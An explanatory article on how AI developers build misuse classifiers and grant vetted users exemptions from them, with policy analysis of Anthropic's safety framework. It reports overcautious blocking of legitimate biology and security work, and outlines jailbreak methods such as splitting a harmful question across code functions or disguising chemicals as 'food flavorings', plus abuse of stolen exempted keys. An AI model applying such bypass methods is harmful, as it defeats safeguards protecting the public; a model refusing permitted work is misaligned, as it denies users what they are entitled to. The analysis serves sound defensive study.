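# Exemption and trusted-access programs that relax AI misuse classifiers for vetted users

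## What misuse classifiers block and why some users are exempted

A misuse classifier is an automated system, separate from an AI model, that scans users' requests and the model's answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags as dangerous. Developers use these classifiers mainly to stop requests that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. They also block virologists, toxicologists and security engineers, whose ordinary work can look much like preparation for an attack. Since 2025, the largest developers, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini), have therefore granted exemptions, which are settings that stop some or all classifiers from blocking a particular user, organization or platform. Outsiders can apply for an exemption or a less restricted model through a standing procedure called a trusted-access program. Developers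 also exempt some of their own staff and contractors.

### How a classifier works

A developer can stop a model from helping with an attack by training the model itself to decline. That puts the refusal into the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, and everyone who uses the model meets it. The developer can also place a second system around the model and let that system do the blocking. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) both appear among the company's defenses, along with later review of usage patterns. For exemptions the difference matters a good deal, because a developer can disconnect an outside filter for one account without retraining anything. (The model may still refuse on its own.)

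Building a classifier starts with a written document, which Anthropic calls a constitution. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic staff sorted uses of the model into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and a middle group that could be permissible but also related to the weapons threats they had in mind. Anthropic gave a simpler example in February 2025, when it said that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. A language model then writes many invented requests and answers for each group, and the developer trains another language model on these labeled examples until it can tell the groups apart. This second model judges live requests using what it learned from the examples, and neither it nor anyone else checks them against the document. It therefore makes mistakes near the boundaries between groups,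 and unusual phrasing can fool it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past an earlier Anthropic system that used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Some scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that never saw the question. The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. This took about 50% more compute than the old pair. To reduce the compute, they added a lighter classifier that screens every exchange first and passes on only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of traffic in one version. The lighter classifier can flag exchanges more readily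 because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

The screens that need the least compute are probes, very small classifiers that read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Google researchers tested probes on attack-related prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that probes need far less compute than a second language model, but that those trained on short texts failed on long ones.

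A classifier of this kind typically produces a score, and the developer picks the score above which it blocks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built at Reflection AI, with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless but difficult conversations. At that setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in held-out tests, compared with 72.7% for a general-purpose language model on the same task. In a replay of earlier attacks on the company's own model, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. It still missed about one harmful passage in fourteen in the held-out tests. A lower threshold would catch more of them but would also block more honest users.

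When a classifier fires, the user may see a refusal or a fallback, depending on the product. In a fallback, the system sends the request to a less capable model and shows that model's answer. Classifiers can fire on content the user didn't type. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks also cover files, web search results and anything else the model reads while responding.

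### Dual-use work

Some requests are hard to classify however good the classifier is, because they involve dual-use work, whose methods or results serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to protect against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who wanted only the pathogen or the toxin could ask for help with the same steps in the same words.

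A newer case comes from gene therapy, which often delivers genes inside the shell of a harmless virus. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the company's strongest models, without specific training for the task, outperformed dedicated protein AI models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a shell. Anthropic saw the result as both promising for therapy and a warning, because the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

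The standard example in cybersecurity is the exploit, code that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner did not intend, such as letting an intruder in. A hospital might hire a tester to write one and run it against the hospital's own network to test its defenses, and a criminal would write much the same code. In a July 2026 post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorted security work into four bands: prohibited (such as ransomware), high-risk dual use (such as exploit development), low-risk dual use, and benign (such as fixing known bugs). For exploit development, the company wrote that context separates the legitimate case from the harmful one: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

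Alfano and colleagues drew similar lines. They counted writing patches as always harmless, stealing credentials as always harmful, and scanning a network as harmful only when its purpose was harmful. Both companies therefore have a middle category in which the right label depends on facts about the user. A classifier's only input is text, and although a user can explain that the test is authorized, an attacker can type the same explanation. Anthropic says it worries that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

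### False positives and the case of Fable 5

A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier blocks. Developers have made false positives rare for narrow topics. Cunningham and colleagues reported that Anthropic's earlier system refused 0.38% of real traffic and that their new one, which covered only weapons of mass destruction, refused 0.05%. At the lower rate, most users would never encounter a refusal.

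Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026, passed most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it no longer trusted that approach because it was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky biological research, and because the models had become better at real scientific tasks. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that greater confidence in the guardrails was very much why the company was releasing Fable 5 then. Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5 that day, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of approved users.

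Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions across all topics, but a working biologist would have met them constantly. Security researchers complained too. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force unit, wrote that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. The problem also occurred outside Fable. In April 2026, the security researcher Graham Helton had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in some new settings of the version-control program git. He described the resulting block in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026).

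Many of the Fable blocks were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model, and the cyber safeguards became stricter within weeks. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both new models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it on July 1 with an additional classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the new classifier interrupted programmers more often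 and added rather little protection.

In August, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its biology classifier. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe in detail the harmless uses it should allow, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. In the company's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework now mostly got through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design did not. Anthropic said Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

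The 85% figure counts all fallbacks, justified and unjustified, so it is not an error rate. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives for the next version of the model, Fable 5.1. That figure also needs careful reading, because part of the reduction came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to search for vulnerabilities, though it still may not develop exploits for them.

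More important for exemptions, most of the requests that stayed blocked in August were blocked as intended. A classifier that blocks a virologist's question about a virus is applying its constitution correctly, and a more accurate classifier would block the question more reliably. Better engineering therefore can't do much for scientists who make vaccines, though it can help students who ask how vaccines work. Anthropic reported that as of September 2026 biology was among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. Yet on the same help page, which by then covered Fable 5.2, it still advised against using Fable models for professional biology.

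### Deciding by who is asking

A developer must therefore loosen the classifier for everyone, block dual-use requests from everyone, or decide based on who is asking.

Loosening classifiers for everyone makes sense where a model adds little to what people can already get. Anthropic reasons this way about vulnerabilities. If many available models can find a flaw, it argues, defenders gain more than attackers from letting Fable find it too. This argument does not hold where the model offers something new. Anthropic's assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make biological weapons help that was not available anywhere else, and loosening the classifiers for everyone would give such people that help. Outsiders have limited means of checking the company's assessments, but the possible harm is large enough that even a skeptic might hesitate to remove the restriction for all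 users.

Blocking everyone avoids this danger but hinders legitimate work. Vaccine researchers and drug developers have to use weaker models, and defenders lose the tools that would show them what an attacker could do. OpenAI wrote in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. A fallback is less disruptive than an outright refusal, but the researcher still doesn't get the model's best output.

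Vetting users gives the developer information that the text of a request lacks. Under Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, as it stood in July 2026, approved defenders could have the block on exploit work lifted, but users could not apply to unblock ransomware or mass data theft. With vetting, the developer no longer has to guess a stranger's purpose from a few paragraphs, but it has to establish who the applicant is, make sure that nobody else uses the account, and notice if it approved the wrong person. Approving the wrong person can expose everything the exemption covers until somebody catches the mistake, rather than the one answer exposed by misreading a single request.

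### Programs from 2025 to late 2026

- May 2025: Anthropic offers vetted organizations exemptions from certain classifier actions at the launch of Claude Opus 4.
- About mid-2025: OpenAI sets up its Life Science Research Special Access Program for select institutions.
- April 2026: Anthropic starts Project Glasswing, which gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.
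- April 2026: Anthropic opens the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), its trusted-access program for security work, with Claude Opus 4.7, as Helton noted at the time.
- April 30, 2026: OpenAI limits GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders under its existing program, Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), according to the security site AppSec Santa (2026).
- July 21, 2026: Google DeepMind announces Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners, as reported in TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).
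- By early September 2026: Google opens the Fairwind Program to a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners, announced in Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.
- October 6, 2026: Anthropic replaces the CVP's single level of access with three tiers, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).
- By December 2026: biologists can apply for Mythos-class models through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP), according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

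## How a developer switches safeguards off for one user

Besides trained refusals and classifiers, developers rely on offline monitoring (reviewing stored conversations) and a usage policy (the contract terms on what customers may do with the model). The technical ways to relax access differ in which of these safeguards they remove. Anthropic's CVP and OpenAI's TAC both keep the usage policy in force for approved users.

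### Exempting an account from a classifier

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts what the classifiers can block for one account. In May 2025, Anthropic gave some manually vetted users access to models "whose output isn't restricted by these classifiers." The exemption seems to have removed those classifiers entirely for them.

The October 6, 2026 version of the CVP is more selective. Anthropic loosens only its cyber safeguards, and how much depends on the customer's access tier. It still prohibits some activities in every tier, such as extortion and mass destruction of data. The model can still refuse requests, and the biology classifiers stay on. Offline monitoring normally continues too, because participants must let Anthropic keep their conversations, though some organizations with a prior exception can use the program with zero data retention.

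OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on its general-purpose models in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), approved defenders get fewer classifier refusals, but OpenAI still blocks requests to steal credentials, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems.

### One model under two names

Anthropic also sells this kind of exemption as a separate product, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two share "identical model weights," and only vetted users get direct access to Mythos 5.1. The 5.2 versions follow the same design.

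The name "Mythos" covers more than one set of safeguards, so two approved users of the same model can have different requests blocked. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it lifted the cyber safeguards for a group of defenders. It planned to offer biologists the same model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place.

In Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers fired so consistently, and sent so much of the work to the older Claude Opus 4.8, that Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to that model. With the safeguards off, the same weights produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts against known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. The test left out some of the browser's other defenses, so this isn't a success rate against a real browser. Switching the safeguards off hardly matters where the classifiers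 rarely fire. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Anthropic reported 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2.

Mythos 5.1 keeps its refusal training, and it refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. But Anthropic found that it cooperated with misuse, and accepted claims of authorization that it could not verify, somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. This weakness matters more for exempted users, because relaxing the cyber classifiers leaves more misuse for the trained refusals to stop, and a thief using an approved account would presumably claim to have authorization.

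### Models trained to refuse less

An exemption from a classifier doesn't help much when the model itself refuses. OpenAI has dealt with this by training separate models. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published on April 14, introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further to refuse legitimate security work less often. The training also added skill at binary reverse engineering, the analysis of compiled software without its source code. Anthropic blocks Fable 5.1 from looking for vulnerabilities in compiled software, on the grounds that attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source.

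OpenAI released the next variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May. The company trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test. OpenAI demonstrated the difference with a published flaw in React, a widely used library for building websites. When asked for a working exploit, the default GPT-5.5 either triggered a notice that the chat had been flagged or declined in its own words and offered defensive tools. For a user with TAC, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber then built the attack and tested it by taking over a local copy of the vulnerable service.

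OpenAI picked these examples, so they illustrate the levels but don't measure them. OpenAI describes the TAC setting as reducing classifier refusals, but the default model itself sometimes declined, and the approved user still got the exploit. TAC may therefore change the model's behavior as well as exempt the account from classifiers.

Even the permissive variants refuse many requests. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* cites OpenAI's own figures, which show that GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of requests and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%. Misuse monitoring and account controls also remain in place. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit zero data retention for customers with access to permissive models, particularly those who use the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI can see less of what they do.

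Fine-tuning a model to be more permissive changes its weights, so every user with access to the model gets the relaxed safeguards. The developer then has to control access to the whole model and test it as a new one. OpenAI reported in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government evaluators in the US and Britain.

### Specialist and helpful-only models

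GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's restricted-access model for biology and drug discovery. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that it beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in a biology research benchmark. OpenAI offered it to approved business customers in the US in April, and to eligible organizations worldwide from September 11, 2026. The announcement explains what an institution must show to get the model, but does not list which biological safeguards OpenAI relaxes for it.

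The safeguards outside biology are clearer. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says OpenAI trained the model from GPT-5.5 and gave it the same model-level safety training in other areas. A pharmaceutical chemist who asked it for malware should therefore get the same trained refusals as an ordinary GPT-5.5 user.

A helpful-only model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests in any domain. Anthropic describes it as a version that exists during training and "does not include any safeguards." The company uses it to measure what a model could do if it did not refuse. In a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier, but the company called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated. Outside evaluators may also test models with and without their harmlessness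 training. Neither the CVP nor TAC offers customers a helpful-only model. Protection against misuse of such a model depends on who can access it and whether the developer keeps and reviews the logs.

### One request from two accounts

Suppose a security tester without an exemption wants an exploit for a known flaw in her employer's own server software, to check that a patch works. She signs in to the Claude app, selects Fable 5.1 and types her request. A probe screens the request and, because it looks related to cybersecurity, passes it to a larger classifier. The system combines the results from both to decide whether to block the request. Anthropic designed this system to stop exploit development, among other things, so it most likely blocks her.

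The app then runs the same request on Opus 4.8, shows her a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. Anthropic warns that the older model has its own safety systems, which may also block the request. If they do, she can rephrase it or apply to the CVP. If she switches back to Fable, her original message is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. If she had turned off automatic switching, the conversation would have paused instead.

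Blocked attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback. On the API, the interface through which programs call the model, customers have to set up the fallback themselves. If they don't, their program receives a normal success code along with a reason for the stop, and a careless developer might not notice the block.

Suppose her employer has Red Team Access, the CVP tier that covers exploit development, on an Enterprise plan. The approval doesn't apply to her until an owner of the company's account creates a role, adds her group to it and grants that role the exemption. She then signs in with her work account, selects Mythos 5.1 and enters the same prompt. The model's weights haven't changed, but the cyber safeguards should now let the request through, and the model writes the exploit unless its training leads it to refuse. By default, Anthropic keeps the exchange for 30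 days to check for misuse.

It is less certain whether a classifier still checks her messages. Anthropic writes only that the program "adjusts" the safeguards according to the tier. The classifiers probably still run but block fewer things, because Anthropic still warns approved users about classifier blocks. If she asked about growing a virus, the biology classifiers would treat her question like anyone else's.

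Under the rules of OpenAI's TAC program in November 2026, when its tiers were called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, an administrator first enabled the exemption for an approved user or project. The user then had to turn on a toggle, which is off by default, before making a request in the programming tool Codex, or name the tier in a field of the API call. Naming the tier doesn't switch the user to a more permissive model, nor does choosing a permissive model grant the tier.

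### What the exemption attaches to

A developer has to attach an exemption to something in its system, and the options depend on the customer's plan. As of October 6, 2026, Anthropic attached CVP exemptions as follows.

| How the customer uses Claude | What the exemption attaches to |
|---|---|
| Pro, Max or Ultra plan | One person |
| Team plan | Every user in the organization |
| Enterprise plan | A custom role, assigned to chosen groups |
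| Claude Console, for programmers using the API | A workspace other than the default one |
| Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud service | A linked cloud account, project or subscription |
| Another company's platform | An account linked through that platform |

An "organization" here is an account, and a company can have more than one. A company's Claude account and its Console account count as two organizations, and approval for one doesn't carry over to the other.

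Exemptions are least granular on Team plans, where the customer can't limit them to some of its users. An accountant on the plan gets the same relaxed cyber safeguards as the security engineer. Anthropic limits the risk by allowing Team customers only Defense Access, the lowest tier. It also tells them not to serve their own customers from an exempted organization without separate approval.

In the Console, a company can divide its API use into workspaces with different members. An administrator can put the security staff in one workspace and exempt only that one. The default workspace is never eligible, and OpenAI has the same rule for default API projects. This is probably because traffic goes to the default unless someone sends it elsewhere, so an exemption there could also cover a public chatbot the company runs on the same account.

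Each exemption is also limited to one subject area. Every CVP tier leaves the biology safeguards on, and Anthropic designed the LSVP to leave on all safeguards outside the life sciences. A vaccine company that wants help with both virus research and network defense would have to qualify under both programs.

OpenAI's approvals are even narrower. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, approval for Daybreak Blue applies only to the authorized person or service, the workspace or project, the model, and the product through which the user reaches the model. In November 2026, for example, Daybreak Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, which required Daybreak Red.

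A developer can also relax safeguards for a product that does only one job. All Claude Enterprise customers can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos but only scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. This gives customers some of the model's capabilities without direct access to it.

### Why approved users still get blocked

Often the exemption isn't on. The administrator may not have assigned it, or the user may be in the wrong workspace. OpenAI's troubleshooting advice includes checking the project, model name and app version. The company also says a change to an API project may not take effect for up to 15 minutes.

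Some blocks occur because the task lies outside the user's tier or a classifier for another domain has fired. Classifiers also block permitted work by mistake, and Anthropic tells CVP members to expect some blocks while it refines the safeguards. OpenAI distinguishes blocks imposed by the surrounding system from refusals by the model. This distinction helps with diagnosis because a wider classifier exemption may not stop refusals the model was trained to make, and a user who keeps getting them may need a different model.

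### Coarse and narrow switches

A coarse switch removes more protection than the approved work requires. If it covers everyone in an organization, an intruder can bypass the safeguards with any employee's password. If it covers all domains, someone could also use a security firm's account to get help with pathogens. A switch meant to stop blocking can also turn off other safeguards, such as the logging that offline monitoring depends on.

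Controls that cover a whole organization also cause problems when a developer withdraws access. When OpenAI detects suspicious cyber activity in a customer's API traffic, it may suspend the whole organization unless the customer has given each end user a separate identifier, which lets OpenAI suspend only the user concerned. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company planned at the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex to move most of its safety checks from whole accounts to single requests.

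Narrow switches give administrators more to configure and users more ways to be blocked by accident. One such switch, a toggle that is off by default, keeps an approved engineer from using relaxed safeguards unintentionally, but it does little against someone who has taken over her account and can turn it on. Limiting the exemption to her role and to one domain still restricts what that intruder can get.

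## What safety frameworks require before safeguards are relaxed

A developer that can switch off a classifier for one customer needs a rule for when it may do so. That rule can go in the developer's safety framework, a published policy stating which safeguards its models need at each level of capability. In 2025, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), contained an explicit test for giving trusted users a less protected model. Anthropic had removed that test by July 2026.

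### The trusted-users criterion

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025, and tied safeguards to capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For a model at that level, Anthropic had to adopt safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). One part of ASL-3 protected the model's weights from theft, and the other, the Deployment Standard, set seven criteria for protecting against misuse.

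The sixth criterion, on exemptions, required Anthropic to establish when it might give trusted users a version of the model with reduced safeguards. Anthropic also had to demonstrate that other controls would "provide equivalent levels of assurance." The suggested controls were vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and plans for responding to incidents. The second requirement is more demanding, because a company can satisfy the first by writing down almost any criteria.

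The criterion covered accounts that another one left out. Anthropic had to hire people to attack its safeguards and show that the attacks would rarely succeed, but only on "generally accessible systems." An account without classifiers is not generally accessible, so that test did not apply. Anthropic made this choice deliberately in the October 2024 edition of the RSP, which reserved intensive attack testing for products open to everyone and relied on access controls and monitoring for trusted users, safety testing and internal use. In plans it published that month, Anthropic called vetting a "compensating control," a term security auditors use for a substitute where the normal safeguard can't apply. It planned to judge applicants on their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended work.

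Anthropic did not define "equivalent." It could mean that each exempted account is as hard to abuse as the classifiers are to trick, or that the exemptions taken together add no risk. Under the first reading, a program could grow from ten accounts to ten thousand and still comply if each account stayed equally well guarded, even though a thief would have many more targets.

The 2025 text was fairly clear that employees working without classifiers needed substitute controls, just as customers did. Anthropic defined its Deployment Standards as covering both customers and internal users, "i.e., our employees." The definition did not mention contractors. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the biological classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

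The equivalence test did not cover security exemptions of the kind the CVP now grants. Version 2.2 had no threshold for cyberattacks, only a promise to keep assessing the danger and to consider measures such as tiered access. The first ASL-3 classifiers covered only biological weapons.

### How Anthropic argued that it had met the criterion

Anthropic published two documents on this when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one, the report announcing the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic wrote that it exempted organizations it already had a relationship with, after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its usage policy. It kept monitoring them and reserved the right to turn the classifiers back on if it saw misuse or work outside the agreed scope. Anthropic concluded that this met the "goal of establishing criteria" for trusted users, which is the first half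 of the requirement, but the passage does not mention equivalence.

Anthropic makes its fuller case in the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the redacted public version of an internal document. An appendix lists the evidence for each of the seven criteria. For the criterion on trusted users, the only evidence is a reference to two sentences on access controls, in which Anthropic mentions only manual vetting and legitimate business needs.

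The rest of the argument comes from a general analysis of how someone might get a model's help with a weapon. Anthropic assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it listed seven ways to get them, which it called threat variants. It gave most attention to variant 1, in which the attacker finds a universal jailbreak on the internet. (A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards, and a universal one works on most questions in a field.)

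In threat variant 4, an attacker abuses an exemption, either by winning approval as a trusted customer or by exploiting a customer who already has it, for example by stealing an API key, the secret code a program uses to identify itself to the model. Anthropic named four controls: vetting customers, monitoring how trusted customers use the model, watching for leaked keys, and setting security requirements for those customers. It believed that together these create "significant obstacles" and make the scenario unlikely.

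The four controls address different attackers. Vetting may catch an impostor, but it does nothing about a key stolen from an honest company. Security requirements and leak monitoring help against theft, though a thief who uses the key himself instead of selling it may leave no trace on a black market. Monitoring of use could catch both the impostor and the thief, but only after the fact. None of the four deals well with a trusted scientist who turns to harmful work inside an approved laboratory, because the questions look normal and the organization passed its checks honestly. Anthropic did not discuss this case separately.

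Much also depends on the phrase "significant obstacles." Anthropic wrote that the danger of AI-assisted weapons was too uncertain for anyone to set a numerical safety target, and it read the Deployment Standard as a duty to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. This is a defensible reading of the standard's overall aim, which was to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. But the sixth criterion had its own wording, and a significant obstacle can still be much weaker than the classifier it replaces.

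### Was the protection equivalent?

Anthropic published measurements of how well the classifiers worked. In a public challenge using an earlier version, 339 people got past the filter on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, and each of them needed at least an estimated 33 hours. Automated tests on the version it planned to release applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, and the system blocked 99.7% of the attempts. The report has no comparable measurements for exemptions. It includes no count of applicants or rejections, no test of whether reviewers could be fooled, and no estimate of how quickly Anthropic would notice a stolen key. The unredacted version may contain some of this, but readers outside the company could not check the judgment of "unlikely" for themselves.

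An exempted account is also more useful to an attacker than most jailbreaks. Anthropic was most worried about jailbreaks that work across a whole field and leave the model's abilities intact, and was reassured to find that most jailbreaks make the answers worse. An account without classifiers works across the whole field with no loss in quality. The only remaining barrier during a conversation is the model's trained refusals, and Anthropic wrote in the same report that many widely known jailbreaks get around these in most models. Someone who steals an exempted key might therefore need only a jailbreak found through a web search.

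Anthropic has a good reply to this. If making a weapon takes months of guidance, an intruder has to keep using a stolen account undetected for that long, and an impostor has to give a name and employer to Anthropic, which monitors the account. By contrast, someone with a public jailbreak can open a new account whenever Anthropic closes the old one. Exemptions could even be a safer route than jailbreaks, provided the monitoring works.

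In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it had given less priority to offline monitoring because it had not found the method "actionable enough to prioritize." In the same report, it still listed the monitoring of trusted customers among its defenses. The two may be separate activities, since in 2025 Anthropic had described offline monitoring mainly as a way to discover jailbreaks, but it did not explain how they differ.

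According to the report, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had exemptions under separate arrangements. Anthropic was also willing to let any number of authorized users access Claude Gov, its product for classified US government networks, without classifiers. Those users work on isolated networks and hold Secret or Top Secret clearances, for which the government has vetted them far more thoroughly than a software supplier could.

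Exempting this many accounts raises the risk even if the vetting stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that in any year one exempted account in 10,000 falls into the hands of someone who wants to build a weapon. The chance of at least one such case in a year is then about 3% with 300 accounts and about 64% with 10,300. The true rate is unknown and could be far lower, but at low rates the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of accounts.

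In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security had to stop. It explained that the biological danger comes from "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models," and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affect that danger. The same reasoning supports an exemption program with a few hundred members much more strongly than one with ten thousand.

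By February the assessment of variant 4 had softened to "unlikely, though not implausible." Anthropic expected to grant more exemptions and wrote that it would have to keep improving the process. It had already made two changes in November 2025. At large organizations, it began exempting individual employees who needed it instead of the whole organization, and reviewers began asking whether an applicant's activities could substantially raise the overall risk of harm. The first change probably matters more, since it leaves fewer exempt accounts to steal.

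Showing equivalence would require a comparison with the classifiers. In 2025 Anthropic said it expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in five to ten, which could serve as the baseline. The matching figure for exemptions would be how often an unsuitable person holds a working exempted account, and for how long. Anthropic could estimate this by having testers submit fraudulent applications and use a supposedly stolen key to ask alarming questions until somebody noticed. If a weapon project needs weeks of help, the argument for equivalence would be strong if staff cut off the key within two days, but would fail if they took two months. Anthropic already tests its classifiers in a similar way, paying outsiders up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak as of February 2026. Neither version of the variant 4 argument includes evidence from a test of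 this kind.

### Do exemptions discourage jailbreaking?

Anthropic also argued in May 2025 that offering exemptions helps protect the classifiers. It expected the incentive to discover jailbreaks to be "somewhat limited," because the classifiers blocked few uses and legitimate users could apply for an exception.

Anthropic did not spell out the mechanism, but it is easy to infer. Most people who look for jailbreaks do not want a weapon. If a filter obstructs thousands of capable people, some will work around it and a few will post the method, which an unskilled attacker can then copy. A virologist with an exemption has no reason to look for jailbreaks. If enough such people stop looking, public jailbreaks should become rarer. Anthropic considered such jailbreaks the most likely route to catastrophe.

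This is plausible for professionals. It doesn't apply to applicants who are rejected, or to people who break filters for fun, reputation or bounty money, who may well find most of the methods. Exemptions also create an incentive to steal keys, because a key that bypasses the classifiers is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Anthropic evidently expects this, since it pays investigators to look for black markets in keys from exempted organizations.

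Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak for its new classifiers. Weak incentives could explain this, as could classifiers that are hard to beat, and the evidence so far can't settle which explanation is right. In its February analysis, Anthropic relied on the record of attacks and fixes and did not repeat the point about incentives.

Half of the original reasoning also no longer holds, because the broad biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 mean Anthropic can't say that its classifiers affect only a small number of uses. The claim about incentives now depends almost entirely on how easily an honest biologist can get an exemption. That claim is in tension with the argument about variant 4, because granting exemptions freely leaves fewer people with a reason to look for jailbreaks but gives thieves and impostors more accounts to target, while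 a strict program does the opposite.

### What became of the criterion in version 3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite of the policy, took effect on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions listed the safeguards required at each level of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, and that commitment remained through version 2.2.

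Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on December 2. It no longer includes the requirement to demonstrate equivalent assurance. Anthropic's notes on versions 3.1 to 3.4 mention no change to the rules for trusted users, so it most likely removed the requirement in the February rewrite.

Anthropic's framework now mentions exemptions only in a table. Under chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic writes that it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards." A footnote describes that column as an overview that adds no separate plans. Anthropic also promises that its measures will stay at least as robust over time. This could be read generously as keeping the vetting and monitoring of 2025 as a minimum,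 but it does not require Anthropic to show that those controls are as good as the classifiers they replace.

Anthropic says it moved away from fixed lists of controls because they proved too rigid, and now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make. That objection is reasonable for much of version 2.2, but it applies poorly to the trusted-users criterion, because that criterion only suggested controls and already required an argument.

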